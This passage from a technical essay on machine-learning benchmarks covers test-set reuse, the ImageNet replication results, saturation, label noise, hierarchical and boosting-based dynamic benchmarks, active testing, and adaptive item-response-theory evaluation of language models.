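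The Ladder limits what model builders can learn from the test. In a dynamic benchmark, the people who write the test also get information from the model, and the Ladder does not limit that.

### A second test set for ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether years of reuse had made real scores misleading. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection. The table shows results for some of the models they tested.

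| | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test and by 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 test, but the order of the models barely changed. Later models lost less than earlier ones, and each extra point on the original test corresponded to 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. If overfitting to the original test had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, since their builders had more earlier scores to learn from. This comparison would not reveal an effect that lowered every model's score by the same amount, so Recht and colleagues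 can't rule one out.

They think the new images were a little harder. For each candidate photo, they recorded the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. Photos in the main new test had an average share of 73%, close to the 71% for the original test. When they used the photos that workers picked most often, with an average share of 93%, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. Both versions contained only correctly labelled photos from the same pool, yet average accuracy differed by about 14 points.

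A margin of 1.4 points is therefore correct, but only for the distribution that the original images came from, which nobody can define precisely enough to draw from again. The margin is easy to misread as support for a broader claim, such as "this model recognises 83% of images".

Model rankings are much more stable. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public rankings with final rankings on unused data in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of severe overfitting. By contrast, strong adversarial filtering can change model rankings even when all the examples come from one dataset.

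Reuse may have done so little damage for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes part of the effect to similarity between models. If models make mostly the same errors, testing another one reveals little new about the test set. The number of classes may also matter. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the worst-case inflation is smaller when there are many classes, at least when the number of evaluations is small relative to the size of the test set. The original attack works on two classes, while ImageNet has 1,000.

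### Richer leaderboards and growing data

The Ladder explanation assumes there is one ranking. Leaderboards for language models often report scores on many tasks, which users can weight as they like. A model that is mediocre overall may be the best for someone who mainly needs translation, so a leaderboard has to reveal that model's results too if it is to serve this user. Builders learn a little more about the test from each of these results.

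In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) calculate how large a test set must be in the worst case when k models are evaluated on several criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size grows with log k, as it does for a single ranking. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k. Going from a thousand models to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

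Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. They created thousands of programs that each sent a prompt to one of two language models according to a random rule, and combined the successful rules by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it showed a program's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task. On average, the combined program came first on the reused test in 48.5% of trials with overall records and 95.2% with task scores, but it never came first on unused examples.

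Nobody builds models this way in practice, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. But the problem could affect dynamic benchmarks as well as static ones, because scoring models on every round, as Dynabench's founders recommended, would create a leaderboard with many criteria.

*Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2024) proves the first guarantees for data that grows while people are using it, so its theorem might seem to fit dynamic benchmarks better. An analyst asks questions about the data, such as how accurate a model is, and may base each question on earlier answers. The system adds a little random noise to every answer to limit how much the analyst learns about individual examples.

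Using fresh examples for every question would leave only ten per question if 10,000 examples were divided among 1,000 questions. With noisy answers, the amount of data needed grows with the square root of the number of questions instead of in direct proportion, if the ratio of final to initial data stays the same. A higher ratio weakens the guarantee.

The theorem doesn't cover examples chosen because models fail on them, since Marchant and Rubinstein assume that every new example is drawn independently from the same distribution, regardless of how the analyst has used the earlier ones. They mention distributions that change over time as future work. Even that extension might not be enough for a dynamic benchmark, where the change depends on the models' answers. The existing theorem would suit a static benchmark whose organisers regularly add new random examples and publish slightly noisy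 scores.

### Where fixed test sets fall short

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks between one month and nine and a half years old, most of them chosen from developers' reports and highly cited papers. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best model by an estimate of its standard error. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is this ratio, so it is close to 1 when the top models are too close to tell apart. They count an index of at least 0.7 as high or very high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 with an index of at least 0.9.

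The count depends heavily on how the study estimated the standard error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the study replaced the number of test examples with its square root, so a test with 10,000 examples is treated as if it had 100. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 87.5%, the index is about 0.73, even though the gap is more than five times its ordinary standard error. With the real test sizes, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the study's five saturation categories. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

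The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five years. This trend alone was not statistically significant, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors when the researchers considered all factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index uses test size. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Keeping the test private made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study recommends dynamic updates to delay saturation but did not measure whether they do.

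Saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task. On MNIST, the best models misread only a few digits, most of them badly malformed, so the benchmark is no longer useful for research.

**Contamination.** If a model has trained on the test questions, the test is no longer independent of the model, and the holdout bound fails. Even if it hasn't seen those questions, it may have trained on more similar material than other models have. The Max Planck essay compares such a model to a weaker student who crammed for the exam, and suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before testing. New examples also help, whether or not existing models get them wrong.

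The bound applies only to what the test contains, which can be an odd selection. Of the 1,000 classes in the standard ImageNet test, 118 are dog breeds and only three are kinds of people. A narrow test can also mislead a field. *Datasets* reports that an older method, the support vector machine, could compete with neural networks at reading digits, which was one reason interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s. The advantage of neural networks on harder images became clear only much later. Combining many tasks widens coverage but makes rankings less stable. According to the Max Planck essay, adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the best models.

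A random split puts the same artifacts into the training and test sets, so a model that relies on them gets an inflated score, and a larger test set only measures that score more precisely. Annotators who try to fool a model have an advantage here because they can write examples in which an artifact points to the wrong answer.

Wrong labels are less of a problem for a fixed test, at least for rankings. Suppose a random 10% of yes-or-no labels are wrong. Models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% then score about 86% and 82%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. The institute's summary *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that, with unreliable annotators, one label per example is the best choice for benchmarking. For example, a majority vote of three annotators who are each wrong 10% of the time reduces the error to 2.8%, but they label only a third as many examples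 for the same money. The extra examples help more than the cleaner labels, because the gap between two models is about 47% larger relative to its standard error with single labels. This calculation assumes that labels are wrong at random. Label errors that some models share can still change a ranking.

The table compares the two designs. Its last row lists two different kinds of guarantee. The holdout bound is about how accurately a test measures models, while the theorems of Shirali and colleagues are about how good the resulting models are.

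| | Static benchmark | Dynamic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The distribution its examples came from, which may lack important cases | In theory, all cases that matter; in practice, the failures annotators find |
| Independence | Examples don't depend on the models, but reuse and contamination make models depend on the examples | Examples depend on the model in the loop |
| Comparability over time | Good, since all models answer the same examples | Poor between rounds; rescoring old models helps, but targeted models stay at a disadvantage |
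| Resistance to saturation | Limited; larger and expert-written tests seem to last longer | New rounds stay hard for the current model, though later models may not improve |
| Sensitivity to label noise | Bad labels keep their original share | Bad labels can make up most of the failures of a strong model |
| Known guarantees | With 10,000 examples, scores within 1.4 points for one model and 2.3 for 1,000 fixed in advance; none this tight after unrestricted reuse | With ideal annotators and correct labels, a vote of three models has a risk of order ε² if the starting data are close to the target; more rounds may not improve on that order; no comparable bound for scores |

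## Designs meant to overcome the limits

The path dynamic benchmark can stall because annotators always search for the newest model's failures and the organiser mixes those failures into the data in bulk. Shirali and colleagues propose two designs that change how failures reach the next model. Other researchers have tried to correct the scores by changing how cases enter the test.

### Collecting the failures of a vote

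In a hierarchical dynamic benchmark, annotators also search for the failures of combined models. The version that Shirali and colleagues analyse has two levels and builds nine models:

1. Run three rounds of a path dynamic benchmark from the ordinary data D₀. Combine the models h₀, h₁ and h₂ into a majority vote, g₀.
2. Collect the failures of g₀ and mix them with D₀. Run three more rounds from this mixture and combine h₃, h₄ and h₅ into a second vote, g₁.
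3. Collect the failures of g₁. Run three rounds from a mixture of D₀ and the failures of g₀ and g₁, and combine h₆, h₇ and h₈ into a third vote, g₂.

The final classifier is the majority vote of g₀, g₁ and g₂. Each step keeps the failures of earlier votes in the training mixture but drops the failures of single models from earlier steps, so no mixture has more than five parts. In a path benchmark, the ninth model would train on a mixture of nine parts.

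This prevents the bad sequence with 800 cases. In that sequence, g₀ gets only case 1 wrong, so case 1 makes up half of h₃'s training data and at least a fifth of every later model's. Builders who err on at most 10% of their data must therefore get case 1 right, so g₁ and g₂ outvote g₀ on it.

The proof of the upper bound (Theorem 4.1) again adds up overlaps between error sets. Half of h₃'s data are failures of g₀, so h₃ repeats at most a share 2ε of them. The limits for h₄ and h₅ are 3ε and 4ε, and adding all three shows that g₁ repeats at most 9ε. In the same way, g₂ repeats at most 12ε of g₀'s failures and 12ε of g₁'s. On the target distribution D, g₀ errs on at most 11ε² + 8εd and g₁ on at most 26ε² + 11εd, where d is the distance between D₀ and D. The votes therefore share at most these errors:

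- g₀ and g₁: 9ε × (11ε² + 8εd)
- g₀ and g₂: 12ε × (11ε² + 8εd)
- g₁ and g₂: 12ε × (26ε² + 11εd)

The risk of the final vote is at most the sum, 543ε³ + 300ε²d.

With d = 0, this is below the three-round bound of 11ε² only if ε is below 11/543, or about 2%.

| ε | Three rounds, d = 0 | Nine rounds, d = 0 | Three rounds, d = 0.10 | Nine rounds, d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.75% | 6.8% | 6.75% | 14.3% |
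| 0.02 | 0.44% | 0.43% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 0.054% | 0.91% | 0.35% |

The constant 543 is loose. A vote of three errs only where at least two of its members err, so the proof counts each of these errors at least twice, and 9ε and 12ε could both be halved. The three-round bound is also loose, however, and comparing the tighter versions of both bounds moves the break-even error rate only to just under 3%. Builders would have to reach that rate on data of which up to four fifths are failures.

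Theorem 4.2 of Shirali and colleagues constructs a sequence whose final risk is at least ε³/2, which rules out their hope that a second level would square the risk again, to the order of ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, the example has 2,000 equally likely cases. Each of the first three models gets 100 of them wrong, and all three miss cases 1 to 10, so their vote, g₀, misses those ten. Case 1 is only a tenth of g₀'s failures, so later builders may still get it wrong. The second and third votes each miss case 1 and nine new cases. Case 1 is the only one all three votes miss, which leaves a risk of 1/2,000.

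Collecting h₃'s failures hardly helps with case 1, because annotators report failures in natural proportions, and case 1 makes up a tenth of g₀'s failures but only a hundredth of h₃'s. The second level therefore multiplies the risk by ε (from 0.5% to 0.05% in this example), whereas squaring the risk would have reduced it much further.

The design takes eight searches for failures, done one after another, compared with two for the three-round benchmark. A third level would take 27 rounds. Shirali and colleagues point out that annotators working on separate branches might find the same weaknesses. Failures also become scarce. At ε = 0.01 and d = 0, g₀ errs on at most 0.11% of D, so finding one failure by random draws would take more than 900 cases on average. Wrong labels then make up a larger share of the recorded failures. If g₀ errs on 0.11% of cases and careless labeling marks its correct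 answers wrong on another 0.5%, about 82% of its recorded failures are spurious. The paper's simulations cover only the path design, so they don't show whether the hierarchy does better with real training.

### Updating the model directly

The second proposal gives up the growing dataset. The model in the loop becomes a weighted sum of all the classifiers so far, and the weight of each case depends on how wrong this sum is about it. The procedure is essentially AdaBoost. Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let H(x) be the sum's output for case x, starting at zero. H is right about x when H(x)f(x) is positive. Each round has three steps:

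1. Give every case the weight D(x) · exp(−H(x)f(x)), scaled so that the weights add up to one.
2. Train a classifier h on the weighted cases. Let r be its risk on them.
3. Add ηh to H, where η = ½ ln(1/r − 1).

With r = 0.1, a case that h gets wrong gains nine times as much weight as one that h gets right.

After t rounds, the risk of H on D is at most

exp(−(1 − 2ε)² t / 2).

The risk falls so fast because exp(−H(x)f(x)) is at least 1 wherever H is wrong, so its average over D can't be smaller than the risk. This average starts at 1, and each round multiplies it by 2√(r(1 − r)), which is 0.6 at r = 0.1. The published formula uses a looser factor of about 0.73, which at ε = 0.1 gives a bound of 4.1% after 10 rounds and 0.17% after 20. After 21 rounds the bound is below 1/800, the risk from a single error on the 800 equally likely cases of the bad sequence, so H would make no errors on them.

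This design avoids the stall because case 1 gains weight each time a classifier misclassifies it. Eventually it has so much weight that builders can't get it wrong and still meet their guarantee.

Shirali and colleagues object that such reweighting requires a sum over every possible case and samples from D. The need for samples is the more serious problem, because anyone who can draw labelled cases from D can use them to estimate the sum, as users of AdaBoost do with an ordinary training set. But an organiser who has a good sample from D has less need for annotators, and reweighting can give more weight to a rare kind of failure only if the sample contains it.

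A slower version needs only the kind of search that ideal annotators already do. They report all cases where H(x)f(x) is below 1, meaning that H is wrong or only narrowly right. Builders train a classifier on these cases and add a small multiple of it to H. Each step reduces the hinge loss, which penalizes only these cases, each by 1 − H(x)f(x). The guaranteed bound shrinks in proportion to the number of possible cases divided by t², where t is the number of rounds. For a million possible cases, it takes 10,000 rounds to bring that ratio to 1%, and there are far more than a million possible film reviews.

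Exponential weights also make wrong labels more harmful. If somebody mislabels an easy case, every classifier that answers it correctly counts as wrong. With r = 0.1, the case's relative weight after three rounds is 729 times its starting value. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives this as the reason AdaBoost handles random label noise worse than LogitBoost, a related method that gives such cases much smaller weights.

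Smaller weights are only a partial solution. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects statements of a result by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio about convex penalties, which keep growing as an example gets more wrong. On some datasets that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, random label noise at any rate above zero leaves one trained with such a penalty no better than guessing. BrownBoost uses a penalty that levels off, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in its favour. But an algorithm that discounts examples that stay wrong may also discount a real blind spot like case 1. The weights look the same whether the label or the model is wrong, so somebody still has to check the labels.

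### Choosing test cases with known probabilities

A test can favour cases that a model probably gets wrong and still measure the model's overall error rate, as long as the organiser knows how likely each case was to be selected. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) start from a large pool of unlabelled cases. A program picks cases at random, with higher probabilities for likely errors, and people label only the cases it picks. Each result then counts in inverse proportion to the case's probability of selection.

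Suppose the pool has 10,000 film reviews and a program flags 1,000 of them as probably sarcastic. The model misjudges 40% of the flagged reviews and 0.5% of the others, so its true error rate is 4.45%. With a budget of 400 labels, the organiser makes half of the draws from the flagged reviews. On average this yields 80 errors among the 200 flagged reviews and one among the 200 others. The raw error rate is 81/400, or 20%, which is far too high. But the flagged reviews are a tenth of the pool and half of the test, so each should count 0.2, and each of the others 1.8. The weighted rate is

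(80 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) / 400 = 4.45%.

Its standard error is about 0.6 points, compared with 1.0 for 400 reviews drawn uniformly. A uniform sample would need about three times as many labels to be as precise.

The example allows the same review to come up twice. Kossen and colleagues never label a case twice, so they use a slightly different weight. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases, picked with probability π, it is

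1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)π) − 1).

If people label the whole pool, M equals N and every weight is 1, as it should be.

To set the probabilities, Kossen and colleagues use a second model, called a surrogate, to guess where the tested model errs. They also give every case a minimum probability, because a rarely chosen case with a huge weight could otherwise dominate the result. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling for the same precision. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed about half as many. When they left out the weights, they clearly overestimated the model's error.

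Free human search does not provide these probabilities, because nobody can say how likely an annotator was to write a particular sentence, let alone all the sentences that nobody wrote. Even ideal annotators, who draw uniformly from the failures of a model A, would not solve this, because the correct weight for each failure is A's risk, which the test was supposed to measure. They would also never select cases that A gets right, so no weighting can recover another model's performance on those cases. An organiser could still use annotators' ideas by letting them name kinds of case to oversample, and then drawing at random within each kind.

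The weights are also correct for other models, but the resulting estimates can be less precise. In the example, if a model had the same 4.45% error rate but made all its errors on unflagged reviews, the estimate of its error rate would have a standard error of 1.4 points, which is worse than under uniform sampling. Active testing also needs a pool that represents D, so it can't reveal kinds of cases that are missing from the pool.

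### Random samples, several models and competitions

A simpler option is to keep a fixed random sample alongside the adversarial examples and report a score for each. If model A gets 900 of 1,000 random cases right, those 900 can be used to estimate another model's error rate on cases A gets right, with a standard error of at most 1.7 percentage points. The organiser has to pay for a second set of labels, and the random sample will saturate as any static test does.

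Searching for failures of several models at once helps only if the models differ, and Kossen and colleagues found something similar for surrogates. They tested a neural network trained on 250 clothing pictures. Using the network's own uncertainty to choose test cases worked worse than choosing them uniformly at random, because the network gave many of its mistakes high confidence. The best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler model that was useful mainly because its errors differed from the network's.

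Bowman and Dahl would keep model failures out of the regular test. They would evaluate systems frequently on a conventional benchmark and only periodically hold competitions to fool several systems. Each competition needs a new group of annotators, however, and the next group may be more skilled. Organisers could check for this by entering the same old model every time and seeing whether people fool it more often than before.

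Replacing the people with models makes such contests cheaper but creates other problems. In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) put 52 language models through six elimination rounds and repeated the tournament 20 times. They describe this as an evaluation that never saturates, since the opponents improve along with the contestants. But in the round where models wrote questions to stump each other, nearly all were better at answering than at asking, and 91% of contestants survived. Survival also depended on which models were still competing. In the standard order, the instruction-following round came first and 35% of models passed it. When it came fifth, 77% passed in one trial arrangement and 31% in another. The overall results correlated at only 0.37 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes. The researchers interpret this as a sign that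 the contest measures different abilities, but a noisy measure of the same abilities would also correlate weakly.

### Matching questions to the model

Some school tests choose each question based on the student's earlier answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models. Its method, Fluid Benchmarking, can give different models different questions, and it selects questions that a model has an even chance of answering correctly rather than ones the model fails.

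The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Hofmann and colleagues estimated a and b from the published results of 102 models. A program tests a new model by repeatedly giving it the question with the highest Fisher information, a²P(1 − P), at the current estimate of θ, then updating the estimate. Fisher information measures how much an answer narrows down θ. For a given a, it is highest at P = 50% and close to zero for questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

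The method was tested on six benchmarks with six models of 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, each saved at many points during training. The table compares the method with accuracy on randomly chosen questions.

| Questions per benchmark | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting ranks on a related benchmark: random | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| The same: Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
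| Fluctuation between successive versions: random | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| The same: Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Correlation of score with training progress: random | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| The same: Fluid Benchmarking | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

On MMLU, the method predicted ranks better and fluctuated less than random selection did with fifty times as many questions. Most of the improvement in predicting ranks came from estimating ability, even with randomly chosen questions, while most of the drop in fluctuation came from choosing questions adaptively.

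Fluid Benchmarking also tends to avoid mislabelled questions, which a search for model failures tends to collect. Strong models don't do much better than weak ones on a mislabelled question, so its discrimination is low and the method rarely selects it. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per 100 that the method selected from MMLU, compared with 0.75 under random selection.

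This protection is weakest at the top of the scale. Every question that none of the 102 models solved gets the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model quickly reaches these questions, and the method can't rank them by difficulty. They are also likely to include questions with wrong official answers. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly. The selection rule also doesn't consider a question's topic, so it doesn't guarantee coverage. A single ability score can't show that two models have different strengths, but versions with several abilities gave worse results in the researchers' experiments.

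*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested other methods for shortening benchmarks. It set them up on the weakest 50% or 70% of a group of models, then used them to estimate the scores of the top 30%. Averaging scores on a random sample of questions worked better than every method except AIPW, which uses a random sample to correct predicted scores. The methods that did worse included one based on item response theory. Fluid Benchmarking was not tested, but it also relies on older models to describe the questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies Fluid Benchmarking's selection loop to safety tests, where the model that matters most may be one outside the familiar range.

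Dynamic Boundary Evaluation writes new questions when the existing ones don't suit a model's ability. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) covers four skills: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and sticking to a correct answer under pressure. For each skill, nine reference models answered every question 40 times, and their results were used to place the questions on a common scale of difficulty. A new model first takes an adaptive test drawn from these questions. If its ability lies outside the range of the nine reference models, a program creates new questions by combining simple requests with features that make them harder, and keeps the questions that the new model passes about half the time. The reference models then answer the new questions so that these can be placed on the same scale.

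The scale was fairly stable. Leaving out any one reference model and estimating its ability on a scale built from the others changed the estimate by at most 0.08 logits. A one-logit increase in ability raises a model's chance of passing a question from 50% to 73%. Stronger models also received harder new questions, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 between ability and difficulty.

Wang and colleagues then tested five models from other families. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and skill, the new model fell outside the range of the reference models, and the team completed the extra search for six of these. The largest correction was for Falcon-H1R-7B on harmful requests. Its estimated ability had been 4.9 on the adaptive test and 3.6 on the full bank. Adding 47 new questions to each lowered the estimates to 3.1 and 3.3. On detailed instructions, however, new questions raised the same model's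 full-bank estimate from 1.38 to 1.76, an increase of more than ten times the stated standard error of about 0.03. The standard error evidently leaves out most of the uncertainty, which comes from the choice of questions.

Like a search for failures, this search can pick out weaknesses peculiar to the target model. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, one of the nine reference models, it looked for harmful requests that the model refused about half the time. Based on the model's general ability, the scale predicted that the model would refuse 83% of them. Adding such questions to a model's own test would make it look worse than its general ability implies. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that language models write and judge many of the questions, which can introduce systematic bias, and that the search is limited to the requests and features on its lists.
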